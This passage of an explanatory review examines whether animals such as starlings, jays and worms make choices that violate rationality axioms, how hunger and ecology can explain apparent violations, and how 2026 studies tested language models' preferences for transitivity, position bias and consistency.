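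The team tried the same method to catch mice in farmland, using 270 traps over two years. Traps with a phantom decoy by the entrance caught the most mice, but the trap types did not differ significantly overall, and a decoy outside the trap did not clearly work better than one inside it. The smell may simply have brought mice to the traps.

The mouse experiments also test the axioms less directly than the slime mould's choice between foods. A mouse could eat from every tray in a night, so it did not have to choose one over the others. The smell of peanut butter may be evidence about where food is, and an option that provides such evidence is not irrelevant to the choice among the others.

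Phantom decoys don't shift all animals' choices in the same direction. In captivity, capuchins, honeybees, cats and túngara frogs shifted towards the available option that most resembled the decoy, whereas the wallabies seemed to shift away from it. Psychologists have names and explanations for both effects. But if researchers count a shift in either direction as a decoy effect, there are twice as many ways to find one by chance.

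### How common are violations?

Researchers have found violations in every major group of animals they have tested at all widely. Hemingway (2021), who studied wild fruit bats, describes the evidence from humans and other animals as widespread, but says the conditions that produce violations are still poorly understood. Violations don't occur in every setting. Frog-eating bats ignored a decoy when they chose between frog calls, and hummingbirds respond to decoys when nectar varies in strength and volume but not when flowers vary in length. It would therefore be a mistake to label a whole species consistent or inconsistent.

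We also can't use counts of published experiments to estimate how often animals violate the axioms. Suppose 100 laboratories test animals that never violate regularity, using a statistical test with a 5% chance of a false positive. About five will find a violation. If only those five publish, every published result will be a violation. In 2002, Bateson noted that the few tests of rationality in animals had all found it lacking. Starlings, fruit flies and ant colonies later passed some tests, but nobody knows how many earlier passes went unpublished.

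Experimenters also choose options that are likely to produce violations. A decoy experiment usually starts from two options between which the animal is nearly indifferent, because a small influence can then change its choice. Iwanir and colleagues searched through thousands of combinations before settling on their best example. Their paper counts as one positive result in a list of studies, yet only 3% of the mixed sets they could classify were fully cyclic. That figure also depends on which chemicals they chose and how many dishes they used.

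These experiments also measured violations in different ways, so their rates cannot be compared. The monkeys' preferences reversed in 8% of tests and shifted in 46%, whereas the other figures are the share of worms that followed a decoy and the share of bees whose choices formed a cycle. To estimate how often an animal violates an axiom in ordinary life, researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a violation and publish whatever they found. They would also have to sample the choices the animal actually faces, and none of these experiments did so.

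## When inconsistent choice can still be good choice

A diner may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call her irrational, because her appetite changed between choices. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, use this example to argue that the axioms require consistency only while the chooser's condition stays the same. An experimenter who changes the options offered to an animal may change the animal's condition too.

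A sensible animal can look inconsistent because its hunger changes between choices. It may also be using the available options to predict its next meal, or following a rule that works well in the wild but badly in a cage. Researchers need a way to distinguish these cases from real inconsistency, in which an animal makes contradictory choices even though its condition and prospects are the same each time.

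### Hunger as a hidden difference between menus

Researchers can describe the options to a human volunteer, but a starling has to learn about them by eating. If the options include a poor one, the bird gets less food while it learns, so it may be hungrier when tested. Schuck-Paim and colleagues asked whether the effects of this hunger could be mistaken for a decoy effect.

Their starlings pecked at coloured keys. Each colour stood for a number of units of food and a wait before the food arrived, and after each trial the keys stayed dark for 60 seconds. Two options formed the main pair, and each bird also met one of two decoys at a time:

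| Option | Units of food | Wait | Food per second of waiting | Food per minute, counting the 60-second interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reward | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Small reward | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Large decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

If a bird considers only the wait that follows its peck, the two main options are equally good and both decoys are half as good. Earlier research suggested that starlings choose in roughly this way. But how full a bird gets depends on the amount of food divided by the wait plus the 60 seconds, which is shown in the last column. By that measure, the large decoy is four times as good as the small one and also better than the small reward. Because some trials offered only one key, the birds could not avoid the decoys altogether, and they ate more in sessions with the large decoy than in sessions with the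 small one.

To separate hunger from the decoys themselves, Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested three groups:

- Ten birds never saw a decoy, but got free food in the amounts that one decoy or the other would have supplied. They preferred the large reward more strongly when they got less free food (p < 0.01).
- Six birds met the decoys without any correction for intake. They tended to prefer the large reward more strongly in sessions with the small decoy (p = 0.06), even on trials that offered only the main pair.
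- Six birds met the decoys but got extra food, so that they ate the same amount whichever decoy was present. Their preference did not differ detectably between the two decoys (p = 0.68).

In the uncorrected group, the birds' preference for the large reward also rose more steeply over a session when the small decoy was present, as would be expected if the cause was a growing difference in how much they had eaten. When hunger was not controlled, the birds' preference moved in the opposite direction to that predicted by one psychological theory of decoys. According to this theory, an option becomes more popular when the menu includes something clearly worse. The large decoy is clearly worse than the large reward because it takes twice as long to bring the same food, so adding it should have made the large reward more popular.

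An experimenter could easily mistake hunger for irrationality in the same data. If we compare two-option trials from sessions with the small decoy with three-option trials from sessions with the large one, the small reward's share of choices is higher with three options than with two, which looks like a violation of regularity (p = 0.049). The violation disappears if we compare two-option and three-option trials from the same sessions, when the birds were equally hungry. An experimenter who tests the short menu first and the long menu later is making the first kind of comparison.

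Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that a mistake matters less to a full bird than to a hungry one. Suppose the benefit of food is the square root of the bird's reserves, and the bird chooses between rewards of 5 and 2 units. If its reserves are 4 units, the large reward brings the benefit to √9 = 3 and the small one to √6 = 2.45, so the bird loses 0.55 by choosing wrongly. If its reserves are 20, it loses only √25 − √22 = 0.31. If animals make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose, the hungry bird will take the large reward more often. The full birds were also slower to start pecking, so they may simply have been paying less attention.

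With only six birds per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate decoy effect in the group with equalised intake, and the difference between p = 0.06 and p = 0.68 is weak evidence that the two groups differed. In an earlier experiment in Schuck-Paim's thesis, six starlings had a weaker preference for the large reward over the small one when the small decoy was available than when it was absent. Because both conditions occurred within the same sessions, hunger cannot explain the shift, which was in the direction the psychological theory predicts. The shift violated only the constant-ratio rule, not regularity.

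### Reinterpreting the jays and hummingbirds

Schuck-Paim and colleagues think hunger may also explain some of the inconsistencies that others have reported. In one of Waite's experiments, one group of gray jays first made 25 choices between one raisin and three, while a second group made 25 choices between two single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, where a jay would feel less safe. The second group was more willing to go further in for three. Waite thought context had changed how the jays valued the options. But birds in the first group had already collected about 62 raisins each, and those in the second only 25, so the second group may have had more to gain from the larger reward.

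Schuck-Paim and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a hummingbird experiment in which the decoy flower yielded 59.5 joules per second and the other two yielded 81.9 and 92.0. Birds that made a fifth of their visits to the decoy would have gained energy more slowly. By their account, the birds shifted towards the flower with the highest yield, which had more but weaker nectar. In Bateson's example of a decoy effect, however, the hummingbirds shifted towards the strong nectar, and a need for energy wouldn't explain that if the yields were similar.

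Nobody had repeated either experiment with intake held equal, so these remain suggestions. As in the starling experiment, researchers would have to produce the shift by changing hunger without a decoy, then present the decoy without changing hunger and see whether the shift disappeared. If it persisted, that would be evidence of real inconsistency, or at least of something other than hunger.

An animal's condition could also cause a genuine violation of regularity even when the experimenter makes no mistake. Schuck-Paim describes a forager that must gather a minimum amount of food to survive but otherwise benefits from checking poorer patches. Suppose a bird has five more chances to feed before dark and needs 9 units to last the night. Patch A brings 3 units per visit and patch B brings 1, so two visits to A and three to B are enough (2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9). Then patch C appears, and the bird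 tries it once and finds nothing. Two visits to A and two to B would now bring only 8 units, so the bird must visit A three times. Adding a useless patch has raised A's share of visits from 40% to 60%.

Schuck-Paim does not think such cases are common. The example works only if food above the minimum is worth little to the bird, and most birds can probably use a surplus.

### When the menu predicts the next meal

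The foods in front of an animal may be evidence about what it can eat next. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that, as a result, an animal that gains food at the highest possible rate can violate both transitivity and IIA. In the paper's model, this happens because a food that is present now may soon disappear, or a better one may soon come back.

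A made-up case shows how this can happen. A bird visits a bush for ten seconds at a time and may find three foods there. A is a fly that takes 1 second to eat and contains 4 units of energy. C is a beetle that takes 7 seconds and contains 5 units. If the bird eats anything else first, the fly and the beetle escape. B is a crop of berries, each of which takes 3 seconds and contains 3 units, and the berries stay where they are. The table gives the most energy the bird can get from a visit, depending on what it eats first:

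| Foods present | Fly (A) first | Berry (B) first | Beetle (C) first | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 13 | 9 | – | A |
| B and C | – | 9 | 8 | B |
| A and C | 4 | – | 5 | C |
| A, B and C | 13 | 9 | 8 | A |

When there are berries, the bird does best to start with the fly, which leaves time for three berries and gives a total of 4 + 3 × 3 = 13 units. The beetle leaves time for only one berry, for a total of 5 + 3 = 8, which is less than the 9 units from three berries alone. Without berries, the bird has no use for the time it saves by eating the fly, so it should take the beetle.

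The bird gets as much energy as it can on every visit, but an observer who recorded only the first thing it ate would find that it preferred the fly to the berries, the berries to the beetle and the beetle to the fly. The observer would also find that adding berries to a choice between the fly and the beetle switched its first choice from the beetle to the fly. This switch violates IIA. It also violates regularity, because the fly's share of first choices rises from 0% to 100% when the menu grows.

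Trimmer had reached a similar conclusion in 2013, using models in which an animal's best choice depends on its state. He showed that the best strategy can violate regularity, and that an option can affect the best choice even if the animal would never take it in its current state. Violations could occur under a wider range of conditions when options did not always last.

Houston published a related argument in 1997. As Schuck-Paim summarises it, an animal's best choice now depends on the choices it will make later, including its mistakes. If the animal sometimes takes the wrong food by accident, a bad option that will still be there tomorrow reduces what it can expect to gain then, and that can change its best choice today.

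*Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a University of Bristol press release about the 2014 model, draws too strong a conclusion. It argues that because some fruits take longer to eat than others, someone's preferences for an orange over a banana and a banana over an apple reveal nothing about whether they should choose an orange or an apple. But the cycle at the bush depends on how much time each food leaves for the next one. If the fly, the berry and the beetle all took equally long to eat, the bird should always start with the one that had the most energy, and its choices would be transitive.

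We can test this explanation by breaking the link between the current menu and the next one. Suppose an experimenter removed the berries as soon as the bird started to eat anything. Each visit would then yield only a beetle worth 5 units, a fly worth 4 or a berry worth 3. A bird that had learned this should prefer the beetle to the fly and the fly to the berry, and adding berries to the menu should not change its choice. If its preferences still formed a cycle, expecting to eat berries later could not justify them, although the bird might be following a rule that works well at bushes where berries last.

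Schuck-Paim and colleagues broke the link in part by mixing two-option and three-option trials in random order, so their starlings could not use the menu on one trial to predict the menu on the next. Within a session, the birds' choices satisfied regularity and the constant-ratio rule.

The model shows that intransitive choices can be optimal, but not that those of the bees and jays were. In BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational*, Trimmer complains that on seeing such behaviour, "people have simply assumed that it is not optimal". He is right to object, but assuming that it is optimal would be no better. To explain the jays' choices this way, someone would have to show that the raisins on offer at one moment predict what a jay will find next, either in the experiment or in the forests where jays evolved.

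### A rule that loses food in the laboratory

An animal may also lose food because it treats a laboratory task like something in the wild. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, gave starlings a choice between two keys. One key led to food 20% of the time. When a bird pecked it, the key immediately turned one colour if food was coming and another if it was not. The other key led to food 50% of the time, and it also changed colour when pecked, but the colour was unrelated to whether food was coming. With either key, the bird waited ten seconds for the outcome and could not change it.

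A bird that wants food should peck the key that gives it 50% of the time. By the last three sessions, however, the six starlings were choosing the informative key, which gave food only 20% of the time, in 99.9% of trials. They lost 60% of the food they could have had, and choosing at random would have raised their chance of food to 35%. When the researchers lowered the informative key's chance of food to 15% and then to 10%, the birds' preference hardly changed, although at 10% they were losing 80% of the available food. At 5% the birds differed from one another, with an average preference of about 75%, and they abandoned the key only when it never gave food.

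This behaviour is highly consistent. It involves no cycle, and a utility function that ranks the informative key higher would predict nearly every choice. But if the only outcomes are food and no food, any expected utility maximiser that likes food would choose the other key. So the birds had a stable preference that did not serve the goal biologists would attribute to them.

The birds had learned what the colours meant. When Vasconcelos and colleagues let them choose between the colours directly, the birds chose the one that signalled food over the two uninformative colours in 89% and 83% of trials, and the one that signalled no food in only 4% and 6%.

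### Deriving the starlings' mistake

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference with a model of a hunting animal. Suppose a predator searches for s seconds on average before it finds prey, chases it for t seconds and catches it with probability p. Each catch contains one unit of energy and takes h seconds to eat. The predator's average energy gain per second is

R = p / (s + t + ph)

R rises with p, so the predator should prefer prey that it is more likely to catch. But suppose that with one kind of prey, it can see at once whether the prey will escape. In the wild it would give up a hopeless chase immediately, so it would spend t seconds only on chases that succeed:

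R = p / (s + pt + ph)

If the animal also ignores its search time, s drops out and p cancels:

R = p / (pt + ph) = 1 / (t + h)

By this calculation, informative prey is equally attractive whether the predator catches one in five or one in ten. For uninformative prey that it catches with probability q, the result is q / (t + qh), which is less than 1 / (t + h) when q is below 1. The informative prey therefore always seems better, unless the predator never catches it.

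In the experiment, the informative key brings two meals over ten choices. The bird waits ten seconds for each meal, and another 80 seconds in total when it knows no food will come. If it leaves out those 80 seconds, it counts two meals in 20 seconds, or one every ten. The other key brings five meals, but the bird never knows during the wait whether food will come, so it counts all 100 seconds, or one meal every 20. If the informative key's chance of food is only 10%, it still brings one meal every ten counted seconds.

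If this explanation is right, the informative key should lose its appeal when the bird doesn't learn the outcome until the end of the ten seconds, because it then has no hopeless wait to leave out. The researchers tested this with six new birds, which almost never chose that key. So the same species, with the same chances of food, came close to maximising its intake.

The team also tested a rival theory, that the rare signal for food attracts the birds because it is a pleasant surprise. For another group, they removed the signal for food and kept the one for no food. These birds at first preferred the 50% key, but within a few sessions they switched to the informative one and eventually chose it in 98% of trials, so they got less food as they learned more about the task.

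A third result is that the time a bird took to peck a key when only that key was available predicted which key the bird would choose when both were lit. This suggests that the bird valued each key separately before comparing the two, as in Shafir's absolute evaluation.

### How well the wild rule would do in the wild

The derivation assumes both that the animal can give up hopeless chases and that it ignores search time. Vasconcelos and colleagues write that the starlings' preference would maximise gains if the birds could use the information. But that is true only if prey is easy to find. If we leave out eating time, the average search must take less than about 3.3 seconds. If search took 25 seconds, as long as the interval between trials in their main experiment, a predator that gave up hopeless chases would average 0.2 catches every 27 seconds with the informative prey, or one every 135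 seconds. With the other prey, it would average 0.5 catches every 35 seconds, or one every 70 seconds.

So a wild predator that used the starlings' rule would also get less food if it often had to choose between two such prey and spent a long time searching. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that this choice is rare in nature. Most foragers meet one prey at a time and decide whether to take it or keep looking, so natural selection has had little chance to improve how they choose between two at once. They also draw on theories of learning in which an animal values a signal by comparing the food it predicts with the food available in the surroundings as a whole. The time between trials affects the surroundings in the same way for both keys, so it doesn't affect the animal's choice between them.

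Separate evidence suggests that starlings neglect such intervals. In the earlier experiment from Schuck-Paim's thesis, the birds preferred 2 units of food after 4 seconds to 5 units after 20 seconds. The interval between trials was 80 seconds, so the option they turned down would have yielded roughly twice as much food over a day.

Psychologists call a decision rule *ecologically rational* if it works well in the environment to which it is adapted, even if it fails elsewhere. The term applies to the rule and not to each choice, and the rule doesn't have to be the best possible, so the standard is weaker than Kacelnik's biological rationality, which requires behaviour that maximises fitness. The starlings' rule of leaving out hopeless waits could be ecologically rational, although they lose most of their food by following it in the experiment.

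Gerd Gigerenzer and Reinhard Selten, who study simple decision rules, argue that this way of thinking "dispenses with optimization". Vasconcelos and colleagues disagree, because they used calculations of probability and gain to choose their experiments. In their view, natural selection does the optimising over generations, and the bird needs only the rule that results. This seems a fair description of their method, but the search-time example shows that the resulting rule may fall well short of the optimum.

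An experiment could test the ecological explanation more directly by letting the birds use the information. If a peck at the bad-news colour started the next trial at once, and the interval between trials were only two seconds, a bird would do better with a 20% informative key than with a 50% uninformative one, but it would do worse if the interval were longer. Measuring how often wild starlings' prey escapes, and how long the birds search for it, would show which case is closer to their normal life.

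### What keeps these explanations from being empty

These explanations preserve maximisation by adding detail to the description of the choice. In one, the bird is choosing food when hungry; in another, the first item of a longer meal; in a third, prey that it could normally stop chasing. They are therefore open to Berg and Gigerenzer's objection that redescription can make any behaviour consistent.

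Treating a food as a different good whenever the alternative changes would achieve little. Suppose a bird prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If A next to B is a different good from A next to C, and likewise for the other two foods, the three choices involve six goods, each appearing once. We can assign a utility of 1 to each good the bird took and 0 to each it left, so that its choices maximise utility. But we could have done the same if it had chosen the opposite way each time. These utilities also don't predict what it will choose when A, B and C are all present, since that menu contains three new goods.

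An animal's state can be misused in the same way to explain away inconsistent choices. Schuck-Paim notes that economists can treat the same reward as two commodities when the animal receives it in different states, and that violations caused by state then "cease to exist". If the state can even include the date, Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple are again different goods.

The best protection is to measure an animal's state independently of the choices it is supposed to explain. Schuck-Paim and colleagues controlled how much their starlings ate, and the time the birds took to peck was a second sign of their hunger. Researchers could count the jays' raisins, but a bird with 62 raisins stored in a tree may be as hungry as one with 25.

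A redescription should also predict something new. The account of the bush could have been wrong about the bird's choice among all three foods, because every total was calculated from energy and time before the choice was known. It also implies that the cycle will disappear if the berries do. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum discussion of the 2014 model, describes the general logic. Someone who expects more B later may prefer A to B, and B to C, without having either preference at other times. We can test this claim if we can change what they expect. The starling experiment on information included such a test, and delaying the news by ten seconds almost completely reversed the birds' preference.

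Many claims that odd behaviour is adaptive have not reached this stage. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* concludes that apparently irrational choices can be biologically rational, but leaves later research to measure how much such biases affect the monkeys' fitness. Until that is measured, the biases might equally be harmless side effects or mistakes that reduce fitness.

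Fixing the description beforehand matters especially for hunger, because its effects are hard to predict. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found that hungrier starlings were more willing to wait for a larger reward, but other studies had found that hungrier animals were more impatient. If hunger can shift preference either way, it can explain any decoy effect after the fact. Schuck-Paim and colleagues avoided this problem by first measuring which way hunger shifted preference without decoys, and then predicting that decoys would shift it the same way.

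Even these precautions leave the goal uncertain. A starling that pecks the informative key may want food and act as if it could escape a wait that it cannot, or it may value early news for its own sake. Both accounts fit most of the data. This ambiguity between goals and errors also has a formal version. If early news had a fixed value, a large enough loss of food should outweigh it, but when the informative key gave food only 5% of the time, the birds behaved too differently from one another to settle the question.

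The hardest distinction to draw is between the animal's state and the effects of the menu. A reasonable rule is that a state has to exist before the animal meets the menu. Otherwise, every effect of one option on the value of another would count as a change of state, and IIA could never fail. The starlings' hunger counts as a state under this rule because they were already hungry when the keys lit up. In Iwanir's experiments, the smell of diacetyl reduced a worm's response to trimethylthiazole, and this seems to have produced a cycle of preferences. One could call the worm's altered sense of smell a new state and its choices within each state consistent, but the rule excludes this because one of the options caused the change. The cycle is therefore a real inconsistency, unless someone finds that the mixture of smells gave the worms' ancestors information about food.

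## Whether language models choose consistently

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An experimenter can test one as they would a starling, by offering it two options and recording which it picks. Unlike a starling, a language model never gets hungry. If every question starts a new conversation, it also has no memory of earlier trials. This rules out some explanations for inconsistent choices in animals but leaves others, such as the order of the options. Several studies published in 2026 tested particular language models against the same axioms. The results may not hold for later models.

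### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They asked each model to choose between two outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas and saving two people, or between two government policies. They asked about each pair in both orders, and if a model chose the first option both times, the pair counted as a tie.

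They then fitted utilities with a method that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that each outcome has an average utility, that its utility on any one occasion varies at random around that average, and that the chooser takes whichever outcome is higher at the time:

P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / s)

Here u_A and u_B are the average utilities, s is the typical size of the random variation in the difference between them, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and s is 1. The chooser then takes A over B 84% of the time, B over C 84% and A over C 98%. A computer searches for the utilities that best fit the observed choices.

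To check the fit, Zhou and Ackerman set aside 5% of the pairs beforehand and used the fitted utilities to predict the models' choices on them. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and type of outcome. The rhesus monkeys' indifference curves provide similar evidence, since they also predicted choices that the researchers had not used to draw them.

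Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because the models almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer. Choices such as one life against a thousand were therefore usually easy to predict. But accuracy also averaged 92.1% on the policies, which involved no such numbers. The fitted ranking mispredicted about one held-out pair in eighteen, so the models' preferences may contain some cycles.

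### Whether fitted preferences work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether their models would work harder for outcomes they preferred, just as a rat that prefers sugar water to plain water will usually work harder for it. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The instructions said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, it came from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which text was better, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

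More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In the rest, the judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), a small preference that may be due to chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement, and a larger gap in utility did not reliably make a difference. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays did not change the result.

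The models could write better or worse when the instructions changed in other ways. When the researchers added a plea to try hard, the resulting text won 76.8% of decided comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. When they told a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled", its text won 61.2%. The models also did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund, since text written after a promise to fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against text written with no promise.

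Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. This seems right for the tasks they tested, but a model may have learned to do its work equally well whoever benefits and still let its preferences influence other decisions. They cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models available, because of the cost. For the seven models they did test, the fitted utility function predicts a model's answers to questions about outcomes, but not how well it writes when the writing is meant to bring an outcome about.

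### Position and extra options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested several axioms separately on twelve models: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and 14B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. It had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

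When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it. To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster took sets of three portfolios in which two choices implied a ranking, and counted how often the third choice agreed with it. Eleven models agreed in 95.7% to 100% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku in 85.7%. These scores are fairly high for options that differ in two ways, since honeybees' choices between such options formed cycles.

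The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical. An unbiased chooser should then pick each letter half the time. Buchanan and Foster scored the models by subtracting the difference between the two shares from 1, so an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.2. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so on average they chose one of the two identical options more than 95% of the time. Six of the seven models with publicly available parameters tended to favour the first option.

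This *position bias* does no harm when the options are the same, but it could decide the choice between different options that a model values almost equally. Buchanan and Foster therefore presented the other menus in different orders and averaged out the effect of position before testing the remaining axioms. The high transitivity scores apply to these corrected preferences. A choice that a model makes when asked only once is uncorrected.

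The models also violated IIA. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others in return and in risk, then measured how much the odds of choosing A over B changed. If the odds change by a factor of k, the score is

2 / (1 + k)

where k is 1 if nothing changes and larger for a change in either direction. If the odds triple, the score is 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Within any one menu, the rule that turns a model's internal scores into choices, known as softmax, guarantees that the odds of A over B depend only on the scores of A and B. The third portfolio must therefore have changed those scores, much as the smell of diacetyl changed a worm's response to another smell.

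These scores make the violations look worse than they are. Suppose a model chooses A over B with odds of 10,000 to 1, and adding a third option reduces the odds to 1,000 to 1. The score is only 2/11, or 0.18, although in both cases the model takes A over B at least 99.9% of the time. Buchanan and Foster say that the order of the models' preferences stayed fairly stable while their strength changed, and that the change would be noticeable only when two options were nearly tied. The scores also test the strict constant-ratio rule, so a low score does not show a violation of regularity, which would require an option to gain share when the menu grew.

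The rankings were stable enough for Buchanan and Foster to fit a utility function to each model:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 30%. The riskier portfolio has the higher utility with Qwen3's β (8.8 against 7.1), but the safer one has the higher utility with Ministral's (4.7 against 0.1).

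### One ranking or several

Fitting one utility to each option treats every inconsistency as random error around a single ranking. This assumption implies strong stochastic transitivity, which researchers can test. If a chooser prefers A to B and B to C, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This is because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and random error is less likely to overturn a larger gap. In the example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the rates were 84% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 98% for A over C.

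A chooser that switches between several rankings can fail this condition even if it follows each ranking perfectly. For example, if the bird that switched among three rankings of worms, beetles and berries used each ranking equally often, it would choose worms over beetles and beetles over berries two-thirds of the time, but worms over berries only a third of the time.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether a single noisy ranking was enough to predict the preferences of seven models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model compared 50 jokes, 50 potential victims of a runaway car, 50 cities by population and 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life. The researchers offered every pair in both orders and with four wordings, and labelled the options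 with random letters.

They measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A was chosen over B 70% of the time, B over C 65% and A over C 60%, the shortfall would be 10 percentage points. They then simulated the shortfall that random error around a single ranking would produce. To avoid assuming a particular kind of error, they used the data to estimate how the chance of choosing one item over another rose with the gap in their overall popularity.

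The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for every model and task, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately, so pooling different prompts cannot explain the difference. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues say they have ruled out "random utility models", meaning a fixed utility for each option plus independent noise. They have not ruled out a chooser whose whole ranking varies, which is also a random utility model in the sense used for the capuchins.

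They propose such a chooser, which begins each choice by drawing one of up to five rankings at random. It then follows that ranking with some error, and occasionally picks an option at random instead. This model usually predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, the fit to the moral dilemmas gave substantial weight to nearly all five rankings. The number of rankings may not be reliable, because in simulations the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five.

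The separate rankings do not necessarily represent different values. Denver is the nineteenth-largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's fitted rankings for population placed it third in two cases and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. This looks like patchy knowledge. Multiple rankings also cannot explain all the inconsistencies. In 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit produced essentially one ranking, even though the earlier test had rejected a single noisy ranking for those combinations too.

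### Evidence against a mixture of rankings

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found less support for multiple rankings. The researchers asked Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. The five models, tested at six levels of severity and with two orders of presentation, produced 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, before any reasoning.

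In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices formed a ranking without cycles. This is far more than chance would produce, since tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs would give such a ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But a mixture of rankings could account for the choices in only 13 sets. Majority choices can be free of cycles even when no mixture of rankings could produce the underlying choices. Suppose a chooser always takes A over B and B over C, but takes A over C only half the time. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so a mixture of such rankings would always choose A over C.

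The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different models and questions. They also tested mixtures differently. Wasson and colleagues required a mixture to match the probabilities exactly, whereas Chawla and colleagues asked whether it predicted choices better than a single ranking did, so a mixture could pass the second test and fail the first.

Position also affected these results. When Wasson and colleagues compared each set with the same choices in reverse order, the ranking or the pattern of violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order moved violations of physical care from the worst of the seven to the second least bad. Position bias can also create an apparent ranking. If an experimenter lists the principles in the same sequence in every pair, a chooser that always takes the first option will seem perfectly transitive,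 and reversing the order will reverse its ranking.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. Their rankings were nearly the same, with violations of physical care worst and disloyalty least bad. Yet Gemini's choices had not fitted a mixture in any individual set, and the average rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of their own individual rankings. As with the capuchins, a consistent average is little evidence of consistent individual choices, because averaging tends to pull conflicting probabilities towards 50%, and a chooser close to 50% on every pair fits a mixture easily.

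### How much of a model's error is inconsistent

Researchers also use the word "incoherence" for something other than violations of the axioms. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error in a model's average answer, and *variance* is the extent to which individual answers differ from that average. The *error-incoherence* of a model is the share of its total error that comes from variance:

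error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a question has four possible answers and three models each attempt it ten times. One way to calculate the error of an attempt is to list a 1 for the answer the model picks and a 0 for each of the others, then take the squared distance from the list for the correct answer. A wrong answer then has an error of 2, because two of the four numbers are off by 1.

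| Ten attempts | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right, 6 with the same wrong answer | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| 4 right, 2 with each of three wrong answers | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 8 right, 2 with the same wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |

The first two models are equally accurate, but the second's mistakes follow less of a pattern. The third makes the fewest mistakes and has the lowest variance, yet its error-incoherence is the highest. This measure can rise because a model's consistent errors have fallen faster than its inconsistent ones, even if the model has not become more erratic overall.

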